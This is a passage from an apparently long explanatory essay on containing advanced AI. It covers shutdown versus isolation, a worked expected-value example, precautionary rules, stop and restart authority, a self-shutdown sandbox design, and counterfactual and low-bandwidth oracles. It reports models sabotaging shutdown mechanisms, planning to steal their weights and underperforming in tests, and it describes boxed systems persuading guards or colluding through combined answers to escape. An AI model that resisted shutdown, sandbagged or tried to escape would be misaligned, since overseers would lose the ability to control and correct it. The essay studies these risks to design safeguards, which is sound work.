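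Shutdown is also easier at this stage than later. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI has no single off switch, because very powerful systems run across many computers. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Stopping an agent in one place may leave its work running in another. A newly trained system has no customers and, unless the developer has connected it to something, no outside accounts. To shut it down, the developer only has to stop running it.

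Unless it has deleted the system, a developer can always move from a strict option to a looser one. Moving the other way is harder, because staff who have talked to a system for a week cannot undo whatever it did to their opinions. This is a good reason to start with a strict option when there is little evidence and waiting would do little harm.

### Matching strictness to ability

Babcock and colleagues offer a rule for choosing among the middle options. They say the container that isolates a system only enforces a policy about who may communicate with it and how. Developers have to set that policy, and should base it on how intelligent they think the system is. This is the basis for the paper's two limits: no two-way conversation above one level of intelligence, and great care even with logs above a higher one. The evidence for the rule comes from the role-playing games, in which some gatekeepers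 gave in despite a financial incentive to refuse.

Under this rule, a system below the lower level could go through ordinary testing. A system between the two levels would go through automated tests, and researchers could read the records. Above the higher level, even reading the records would be hazardous, so the developer would have few options beyond shutdown and tests that report only pass or fail.

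The rule doesn't define a threshold for either level or give a way to tell whether a system is above or below it. A developer who has to test a system to find out must therefore choose how to test it before the rule can help. The rule is also based on general intelligence, but in the persuasion experiments a small model with the right help could match a larger one. A developer could adapt the rule by using estimated persuasive ability instead and assuming the system is at the higher level until tests give a reason to think otherwise.

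Babcock and colleagues also grade containment by how much it hinders work with the system. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment severely limits what anyone can do with it. Restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment. They consider this effective at preventing a system from talking its way out, but it would make the system much harder to study. In 2016 they thought that research at the time needed only light containment, and that this would probably not be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

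*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats isolation as temporary. Researchers would use it to test a system while they build in more durable forms of safety, such as a disposition to let people correct mistakes in the system.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the quality of the available test. All the figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

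Suppose that a new system is worth 5 if people can use it. There is a 1% chance that it is a dangerous persuader, and if it is, a 10% chance that contact leads to a loss of 10,000. The expected value of letting people talk to it immediately is

5 − (0.01 × 0.10 × 10,000) = 5 − 10 = −5.

Shutting the system down has a value of 0, the same as having no system. Immediate contact has a negative expected value, so it is worse than shutdown even though it would turn out well 999 times in 1,000.

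Now suppose that the developer can isolate the system and run a test that costs 1. The test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and the developer releases only systems that pass. The chance that the system is safe and passes is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. The chance that it is dangerous and passes is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The expected value of isolation is

5 × (0.891 + 0.002) − (0.002 × 0.10 × 10,000) − 1 ≈ 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 1.5.

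Isolation is better than both shutdown and ordinary testing if the test catches 80% of dangerous systems. Isolation and shutdown are equally good if it catches about 65%, and if no available test catches that many, the developer should shut the system down.

Shutdown also wins when the possible loss is very large. With the 80% test, the best choice changes as follows.

| Possible loss | Best choice |
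|---|---|
| Below about 1,900 | Immediate contact |
| About 1,900 to 17,300 | Isolation and testing |
| Above about 17,300 | Shutdown |

A better test can make isolation worthwhile at higher stakes, but the detection rate it needs soon becomes unrealistic. If the possible loss is 100,000, the test has to catch about 96.5% of dangerous systems, and if the loss is 1,000,000, it has to catch about 99.7%. Researchers would need to try the test on hundreds of known dangerous persuaders to confirm a rate that high.

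The calculation assumes that the test itself is safe. If a dangerous system had about a 1.5% chance of causing the same loss during the test, isolation would be no better than shutdown. The calculation also assumes that shutdown is final, but a developer that stores the weights can wait for a better test. A test that caught 95% of dangerous systems would raise the value of isolation from 1.5 to about 3.0, so waiting for it would be worthwhile if the delay reduced that value by less than 1.5.

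### Tiny chances of enormous losses

This kind of reasoning seems to rule out too much. If the possible loss is 10 billion, then a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs a benefit of 5. No one can prove that a new system, even a chess program, has a smaller chance of causing such a loss.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises this problem for precautionary rules in general. Unless a rule makes an exception for small risks, even a slight increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. But it also argues that both obvious kinds of exception violate a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. An exception can fail because small risks add up. If a developer ignores every risk below one in 1,000 and releases 1,000 systems that each fall just below that threshold, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, assuming the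 risks are independent. A developer that wants to ignore small risks should therefore limit the total risk from all its releases, not just the risk from each one.

Some writers accept much of the strict conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economist Weitzman, and by the economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich, as showing that deep uncertainty about catastrophe warrants aggressive precaution because standard expected-value calculations break down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which concerns worst cases whose probability nobody can estimate. The paper concludes that the principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. But regulation can be much weaker than a ban, such as a rule requiring a test before contact.

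Other writers limit the rule to certain cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In the worked example, maximin always selects shutdown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only if four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees;
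- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

The requirement of realism excludes the chess program. It probably also excludes a system that controls people with a few words, since nobody has demonstrated one. A system that might win over a guard could meet the requirement. But the condition about gains would still often fail, because a hospital waiting for a better diagnostic system cares a great deal about what it would lose.

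Another rule, minimax regret, takes forgone benefits into account. Regret is how much worse off the developer ends up than it would have been with the best choice, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the worked example, shutdown forgoes at most 5, while contact could leave the developer 9,995 worse off than shutdown would have, so the rule selects shutdown. It would still do so if the benefit were 4,000, even though contact would then have an expected value of 3,990, because it ignores how unlikely the loss is.

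The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, and a measure is reasonable if it is effective and proportionate and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This is the most useful of these rules for a developer, because it requires evidence about the system and favours trying isolation before shutdown. It also means that far-fetched stories for or against shutdown are not good reasons to act without evidence. One such story is that there is a tiny chance that a system the developer deletes before reading its output might have helped to stop the next pandemic.

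### What holding back costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a forceful case that delay has victims too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might one day prevent many of those deaths. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and about 1,400 with it, because new medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

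(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33%.

The calculation counts only people already alive, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as supporting the acceleration of AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

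Still, Bostrom's argument is not a strong objection to a short no-contact period. In his model, if safety research reduces the risk over time, launching immediately is best when the initial risk is low, but a delay of up to several years is often best when it is higher. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is roughly when a no-contact period would fall. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The daily death toll is relevant only if holding back a particular system delays the cures, and few systems are likely to be that important.

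False alarms are a more routine problem. In the worked example, the test would fail 107 of every 1,000 systems, and 99 of those would be harmless. The developer would give up 495 units of benefit from the harmless systems but avoid an expected loss of 8,000 from the other eight. Isolation would remain better than shutdown until the test wrongly failed about 40% of safe systems. The developer can recover some of the lost benefit by storing and retesting the systems that fail.

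Idle hardware adds to the cost, though usually not for long. A developer that pays, say, $2 million a day for computers reserved for a new model would lose at most $28 million in a two-week wait. It could recover part of that by using the computers for an older model or another training run.

Pressure from staff may be harder to manage. The people who built the system want to see it work, and they may know that a rival will not wait. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that companies that observed models planning to steal their own weights kept finding reasons to dismiss the incidents, such as that a model was too incompetent to succeed or a test was too contrived. Either explanation could be correct in a given case, which makes it easy to accept one every time. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher will break an important safeguard to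 get around a restriction that is delaying the work. A moderate rule may therefore protect people better than a strict one if staff are more likely to follow it.

### Deciding in advance

Perez argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional problem as well as a technical one, because someone must have the authority to stop it and people must agree on what evidence is enough and whose judgement counts. He had two language models independently classify reported incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where AI had caused harm by producing information, a stop was usually technically possible, but nobody had clear authority to order it. Classification by language models is only rough evidence, but persuasion in a chat window seems to fit the same pattern, since an engineer can easily end the program but may not know whether she is allowed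 to.

A dispute in June 2026 shows what happens when nobody has settled these questions beforehand. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Full access returned on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the method. The case concerned national security, not persuasion, but a developer and its safety staff might likewise disagree about who decides and on what evidence.

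Most existing rules would not have settled this choice. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume.

A developer could give different people the power to stop a system and the power to restart it. Stopping a system that nobody uses yet injures no one, so every member of the team could have that power, just as any passenger may press the stop button on an escalator. But permission may not be enough. Perez describes a man who became caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. The developer should also name a person whose duty is to stop the system.

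Restarting should require agreement from people who have had no contact with the system and do not stand to gain from its launch. If each person has a 1% chance of giving in to a bad argument and their errors are independent, requiring two to agree reduces the chance of a mistaken restart to 0.01%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an argument that persuades one careful person may well persuade another.

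The developer should make these rules before training begins, when the system cannot yet have influenced the people writing them. Once people have used it, an argument for relaxing the rules might come from the system, perhaps through a colleague who sincerely believes it. Staff also feel less pressure to relax the rules before they have spent months waiting for the result. The rules should state which signs lead to which option, who decides, and what results would permit a less restrictive option. They should also set a review date, so that a false alarm does not keep a useful system in storage indefinitely.

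Rules written this early will sometimes be wrong, because the people writing them cannot foresee every kind of system. The developer could let anyone on the team impose a stricter option at once, but require the same independent people to approve a looser one and record their reasons.

### A system built to shut itself down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes a system that would shut itself down once it became capable enough. The usual fear is that an advanced system will resist shutdown, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, and more realistic scenarios in which the rate was about 16%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the case for expecting such resistance needs substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that understanding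 the resistance better would help developers judge whether preventing it is worth the drawbacks.

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's primary goal, with useful work as its second choice when it cannot reach the off switch. The developer would put the system inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developer can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so any ability that would worry the developer should also be enough to escape it. Once out of the inner sandbox, the system finds an off switch and uses it.

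For persuasion, the system could trigger its shutdown by solving a set of puzzles about what other people think and believe, which should be easier than manipulating someone. Alternatively, a public web page could shut the system down if anyone visits it, since a system that could manipulate people should be able to get someone to open the page.

In ordinary tests, a system may deliberately do worse than it can. This design gives it a reason to show its full ability, because success advances its goals. But the design does not replace a no-contact period. To be useful, the system has to communicate with people while it is still looking for a way out, and if manipulating those people is easier than solving the puzzles, it may influence them first.

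Conitzer sets out conditions under which the method would prevent developers from ever building a dangerous system. The conditions must hold for every dangerous combination of abilities **c**. Some weaker combination **a** must be enough to leave the inner sandbox. Before anyone builds a system with abilities **c**, developers must test one with abilities **b**, where **a** < **b** < **c**. That system must immediately leave the sandbox and shut itself down, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones.

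He calls these assumptions rather strong and gives reasons to doubt them. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a system's abilities might jump from below **a** to above **c** without a test in between. Training might also give the system a somewhat different goal from the intended one, which could lead it to finish its other work before shutting down or make large changes in the world to ensure that the shutdown succeeds. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the goal could go wrong. If a system comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on to keep taking them.

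Even a successful shutdown could cause trouble, because people might by then depend on the system. Conitzer also expects developers to be tempted to turn it back on and make the switch harder to reach. They are required to stop at that point, but Perez thinks no engineer can guarantee that they will. If they instead strengthened the inner sandbox after every shutdown, they would eventually be running a dangerous system that could no longer reach the switch.

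## Restricting what a contained system can say

A developer that isolates a system instead of shutting it down still has to decide what output people may read. A system with no output is useless, but isolation does little to stop a system that can write freely from persuading its readers. A developer can allow some output and try to remove either the system's incentive to persuade or its opportunity. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a design for each. Its counterfactual oracle gains nothing by persuading anyone, and its low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list of answers.

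### Why an oracle might try to persuade

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, though its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. At least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, perhaps by bribing or threatening them or by giving advice with consequences they did not foresee. Release brings the maximum reward, so an oracle that chooses whichever answer brings the most reward will give that one, whatever the question was.

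A design that is safe under these assumptions does not depend on estimating how persuasive the system is, which is hard to do before anyone has talked to it. The assumption about reward is also less extreme than it looks, because even an oracle rewarded only for accuracy might earn more reward after its release, when it could make its own predictions come true.

The operators could switch the oracle off before reading each answer, so that it never benefits from being released. But it would not benefit from giving a correct answer either, so it would be safe but useless.

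### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Each question is a separate episode:

1. The operators ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random draw decides whether this is an erasure event, in which no person ever sees the answer.
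4. Usually it is not. The operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. In the rare erasure events, an automatic process waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Switching the oracle off is routine here, unlike shutting down a suspect system before any contact, and the operators can restart it for the next question. The draw must also be unpredictable, because a system that knew beforehand which answers would count could give accurate answers in those cases and any answers at all in the others. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related scheme in which the choice comes after the system has answered.

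The reward is

*R* = *I_E* · *S*(*F*, *o*).

*R* is the oracle's reward, *F* is the quantity the operators asked about, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *E* is the erasure event, and *I_E* is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which here means its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

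With that choice, let *p* be the probability of erasure, *m* the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer, and *V* the variance of *F* in the same circumstances. The oracle's expected reward is then

−*p* × [*V* + (*m* − *o*)²].

The oracle cannot change *p*, because the draw is random. It cannot change *V* or *m* either, because an answer that nobody reads does not affect the outcome. It can change only (*m* − *o*)², which is smallest when *o* = *m*. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where no one sees the prediction.

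Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8 if nobody reads the oracle's forecast. A forecast of 6 has an expected squared error of 4, and a forecast of 10.5 has one of 24.25. If the forecast is erased unread 1% of the time and scored only then, the expected rewards are −0.04 and −0.2425, so 6 is the better answer. A message written to win the oracle's release would get zero reward if people read it, as any answer would, and would score badly as a forecast if it were erased.

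*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same result with diagrams in which arrows run from each thing to what it affects. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the world and from there to the reward, so the system can increase its reward by changing the world. A counterfactual oracle's reward is fixed at zero when people read its answer, so no arrow leads to the reward. When the oracle can receive a reward, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

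Other designs can produce the same kind of answer. The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) plans its answers as if the people reading the screen would always see a blank. Armstrong (2019) concludes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a counterfactual oracle does not need a reward, because a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can also be counterfactual.

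None of these designs limits how much the oracle can write. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow it to answer many questions in one episode, with a reward that adds up the separate scores. This makes the oracle more useful, but it also leaves room for persuasion if the incentive to persuade somehow returns. An accurate forecast can also be persuasive without any such incentive. If someone asks the oracle to predict the speech a gifted politician will give next year, a good prediction will be a moving speech.

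### Answers that change the outcome

The counterfactual oracle's answers describe a world slightly different from the one in which people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns between 0 and 25. If people see it, investors and customers react, and each company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast.

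Take a company that would earn 6. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, the operators publish it, and the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The oracle correctly predicted what would happen if its forecast was erased, but its prediction was 1.8 too low when the forecast was published. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. More training cannot remove the remaining error, because the network is learning to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecast.

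A forecast that stays correct after publication has to satisfy *x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5. This answer is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true because people believe it. It is more accurate than 6 in the ordinary sense, but the forecast has raised the company's profit by 75%. Someone who knew the reaction formula could calculate 7.8 or 10.5 from the oracle's 6. Real markets have no such formula, so the counterfactual answer is most useful when few people see it or when the outcome hardly depends on what people believe.

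The company example has only one self-confirming answer, but other questions have several. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine an event that would have an 80% chance of happening if the oracle published a forecast of 80%, and a 30% chance if it published 30%. Either forecast would be correct. Under squared error, the expected penalty for a correct probability *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second. An oracle that minimised its penalty would therefore publish 80%, making the event much more likely than the other forecast would, although it was asked only for a prediction. Rubi and Johannes suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead, so the same preference for predictable outcomes could be disastrous on a larger scale.

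*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper produced with the help of an AI assistant, proposes that an oracle should report a set of values when its answer can influence the outcome, so that it does not choose between possible predictions. When the answer has no influence, the set shrinks to a single ordinary estimate. The people reading the set must still decide what to do, and they may focus on one end of it.

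People react to AI predictions even when they have very little information. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) told participants that one box held $1 and another held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. They were also told that an AI had predicted their choice and put the $3 in the uncertain box only if it expected them to take that box alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more, but 41 of 100 participants gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. Across two studies with about 800 people, being told about the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

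No AI had predicted anything, and the participants did not see a prediction before choosing, so no message persuaded them. Believing that a machine had predicted their behaviour was enough to change it. The effect is not specific to machines, since a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect in written scenarios. The effect also does not let a system steer people towards a goal of its own. But it suggests that a developer cannot eliminate an oracle's influence just by shortening its answers.

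In another of their experiments, participants played five rounds against a prediction that never changed, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of it may have a simpler explanation. The gain came from people for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". Their uncertain box was empty every time, so after a few rounds they had good reason to take the dollar.

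### The price of hiding answers

The oracle learns only from erased answers. At a 1% erasure rate, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. A 50% rate would need only about 2,000, but the operators would never see half of the answers. Automatic scoring also has to wait for each outcome, so a question about profits in three months gives no feedback for three months. Rubi and Johannes list the expense and the delay among the scheme's drawbacks.

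A developer could train the oracle on old questions with known answers, then use erasures to keep it accurate as the world changes. A participant in the forum discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggested this after others complained about slow learning. The oracle cannot learn from old questions what to do when its answer could affect the outcome, because they include no such cases. Rubi and Johannes note that a system trained only on old questions could learn to predict either the world with its answers or the world without them. Fresh erasures are supposed to make it predict the world without its answers.

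One participant in the same discussion worried that an oracle that is still learning would try many answers, that people would read nearly all of them, and that one might be dangerous by accident. Another replied that the chance of hitting on such a message at random is infinitesimal. That reply is convincing for a program that starts with random strings, but less so for a language model, which has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including persuasive writing such as advertisements and sermons.

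If the oracle trains on every episode, 99% of its rewards are zeros unrelated to the quality of its answers. The critic also objected that these zeros could interfere with learning, but agreed that not training on those episodes would solve the problem.

A harder problem is that the operators still want to know the erased answer, and the obvious next step is to ask again. If they read the second answer and act on it, the outcome used to score the erased answer is no longer independent of the oracle. Rewording the question does not help, because closely related answers can carry the same information. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting an erased question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle would be predicting a world influenced by the second oracle's answer.

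The company example shows what could happen if two firms ignored this rule. Suppose each has an oracle, and whenever one oracle's forecast is secret, the public acts on the other's. If the second oracle publishes 6, the first learns that the company earns 7.8. If the first then publishes 7.8, the second learns that it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The next step gives about 9.53, and the forecasts approach 10.5, the self-confirming answer that the design was meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes describe the same process with two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. In this case the result is harmless, but with several self-confirming answers the two oracles might settle on any of them. To prevent this, rival companies would have to coordinate their erasures, and they have little reason to tell each other what they are asking their oracles.

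### The low-bandwidth oracle

A more direct approach is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can give only answers from a list that the developer has checked to make sure none could lead to its release. In the simplest version, the only answers are yes and no. Even if the oracle would prefer an answer that frees it, it can't give one. For more general questions, the developer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. Nobody knows that length, so a careful developer would have to set the limit very low.

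People always read this oracle's answers, and it earns its reward from what happens afterwards. Suppose that it has to name the company whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. With 32 companies, the best earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the second best earns 30/31, or about 0.97.

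The oracle can still give self-confirming answers. Suppose, in a variation on the earlier example, that the companies would earn 0 to 25 if the oracle named none of them, and that being named raises a company's profit by 30%. The oracle has to name the company that will earn the most. If it names the company that would have earned 20, that company earns 26 and comes first. The companies that would have earned 21, 22, 23, 24 or 25 would also come first if named. Six answers therefore earn the full reward, and the oracle can choose among them for any reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

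Some useful questions have no obvious right answer, even afterwards. If the operators ask which research project to fund, they will never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice together with a project picked at random, and basing the oracle's reward on how much better its choice did. People can judge this subjectively, but this exposes the judges to whatever influence the project has on them.

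An oracle must also care only about its reward for the current question. If it cared about its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of harmless answers that became dangerous together. Two oracles could also give answers that are dangerous only in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a developer who trusts messages of up to five bits. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question, so five bits can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 options. To answer a question with 1,024 possibilities, the developer asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The developer has checked 32 answers for each oracle, but the operators read the answers as a pair, and one of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs might be a message that frees both oracles.

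This danger disappears if the operators can check the first half, give the reward for it and end the episode before asking for the second half. If they can only judge the halves together, each oracle has a reason to contribute its part of the dangerous message. Four five-bit answers already allow over a million combinations, so a developer who adds another question whenever the list seems too restrictive will soon have built an ordinary text channel.

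A short answer can also have a large effect if much depends on it. If operators ask an oracle "Is it safe to connect this system to the internet?", a yes amounts to a release. The list of permitted answers limits what the oracle can express, but the operators decide in advance how much depends on each answer. They should ask a low-bandwidth oracle only questions where any permitted answer would be tolerable if it were wrong, which excludes most questions about the oracle's own safety.

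### Proofs, code, length and medium

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) collects several other proposals for restricting a system, including limiting it to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after each question so that it cannot gradually persuade a person. The common restrictions compare as follows.

| Restriction | What it removes | What still gets through |
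|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of answers | New arguments, promises and threats | A bad choice from the list, or a dangerous combination |
| Pass or fail from a proof checker | All wording | The choice of which theorems to prove |
| Proofs or code that people read | Most ordinary argument | Comments, names and hidden effects of the code |
| Reset after each question | Memory of the person asking | The effect of a single answer |
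| Short, slow replies | The advantage of writing more and faster | The persuasive skill of a very good human |
| Text without voice or video | Tone of voice, faces and fabricated footage | Any written argument |

Formal proofs offer the strongest protection. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof the most powerful tool people have for controlling advanced AI, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes little computation. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a strict way to use proofs. People write a theorem in a formal language, and the AI supplies a proof that only a checking program reads. The program reports whether the proof is correct and then discards it, so people receive only one bit of information.

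The method also works for other problems in the class called NP, where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, a dispatcher could ask whether ten vans can make a given set of deliveries in one day, and the AI would have to supply routes for the checker to test. If the checker then discards the routes, the dispatcher learns only that a solution exists. To use the solution she needs the routes themselves, and releasing them lets the AI send a much larger message than a "yes".

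The system still has some control over the single bit. It cannot get a "yes" for a false theorem, but it can get a "no" for a true one by withholding the proof. A "no" therefore means only that the system supplied no valid proof. A mathematician who gave the system hundreds of theorems to prove might follow the lines of research that it chose to support.

A correct proof may also prove the wrong thing. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a proof checker such as Lean establishes that the proof fits the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a company wants a guarantee that a program never leaks customer data, but the formal statement mentions only email. Even a flawless proof would not rule out leaks by other routes. This is a danger even with an honest system, and a greater one if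 the system helps write the statements.

Restricting a system to code is a much weaker safeguard than restricting it to proofs. Programmers read comments and variable names, which can contain ordinary sentences. A developer could strip these out automatically, but the remaining code still does something when a computer runs it, so it can affect the world without persuading anyone. The code would need to run on an isolated computer, preferably with a proof of what it does.

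Sarma and Hay favour oracles that deal only with mathematics, built from theorem provers and computer algebra systems (programs that manipulate equations exactly). They think such an oracle would be fairly safe if people used it only for mathematics. But if it were part of a larger system, it could give answers that people find too difficult to verify, and the larger system could exploit the oracle's flaws to manipulate people.

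Short, slow replies have the best experimental support of any limit on free text, but they still left AI about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Nobody would normally give such a debater unlimited time with a guard, and a daily limit on total words would restrict that contact better than a limit on each message.

Restricting a system to text has weaker support. It makes sense to withhold a synthetic voice or a convincing face, which might win a listener's trust, and to block fabricated video. But the experiments in which AI out-persuaded experts used typed conversation, so this restriction still allows the one medium in which researchers have measured the advantage. The main practical benefit of the restriction may be that text is easy to store, shorten and filter. A filter that removed every harmful text would be unachievable, for reasons related to the proof that perfect containment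 cannot be computed, but people can check short output, such as a list of 32 company names, themselves.

### What the safety claims assume

The counterfactual oracle is safe only if it cares about nothing except the reward for the current episode. A participant in the *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* discussion pointed out that an intelligent system would expect a nearly identical copy to face a similar question tomorrow. If it wanted that copy to succeed too, it would again have a reason to escape. The usual reply is that developers can make the system care only about the current question. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce such a system by default, but they say current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

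The training method affects whether a model learns to care about future episodes. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a method that leaves a model unchanged whenever it succeeds and scrambles it completely whenever it fails. After a very long time, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, and a model that made its future questions easier would be especially likely to survive. The method would therefore select for a model that cared about future episodes, even if nobody intended it. The commenter first thought that this might apply to common training methods but later withdrew that part of the argument. Most methods in use make small adjustments based on the current episode alone, so they give a model no direct incentive to accept a lower score now for a higher one in later episodes. The model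 might still acquire longer-term aims for other reasons.

The automatic scorer must also be beyond the oracle's influence. In principle it can be simple, since it only has to subtract one stored number from another and square the result. But the outcome still has to reach it from the outside world, and the sealed store has to stay sealed. Critics of the design say that it only moves the difficulty, because the developer now needs a machine that a superintelligence cannot tamper with. A subtraction program is certainly easier to protect than a human being, but the protection has to be very good, since nobody may look at the erased answers to see whether something has gone wrong. The *online supervised learning* post adds that an oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will later seize control of its rewards, and might answer to suit them. For such reasons the post disputes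 Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are "both safe and useful".

Finally, the scorer must be able to check the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and records the result. Predictions of share prices and rainfall are easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a policy is wise or an argument is sound, and these are often the questions on which people would most like a superhuman adviser.

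Today's language models meet these assumptions only in part. In the first stage of training they predict text that people have already written, so their answers cannot affect the score by changing the world. Later training on human ratings rewards a model when a rater reads its answer and likes it, whereas the counterfactual design gives no reward for an answer that people read. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on human ratings explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. Automatic marking of mathematics and programming exercises comes closer to the counterfactual design, but the same model usually goes through both kinds of training.

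A developer cannot turn an existing chatbot into a counterfactual oracle just by hiding 1% of its answers, because earlier training may already have taught it to please its readers, and nobody can easily confirm that a few thousand erased forecasts have removed the habit. The low-bandwidth design is much easier to apply, because software outside the model can discard any output not on the approved list, whatever the model's aims are. But it works only if staff read nothing else the model writes. Many current models produce pages of reasoning before a one-word answer, and an operator who reads those pages sees the model's whole argument.

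Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of training that would avoid creating the incentive. The predictor in their Scientist AI design learns to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed collection of evidence. Its training never depends on what happens after anyone uses its answers. The data also distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the predictor treats a persuasive speech as a fact about the speaker and does not learn to imitate it. The approach aims to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences, while earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence.

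The predictor can still help with practical decisions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), another program proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate layer of software compares them with safety limits before allowing the patch. In the version Bengio and colleagues describe, the system can also withhold an answer if releasing it seems too likely to cause harm.

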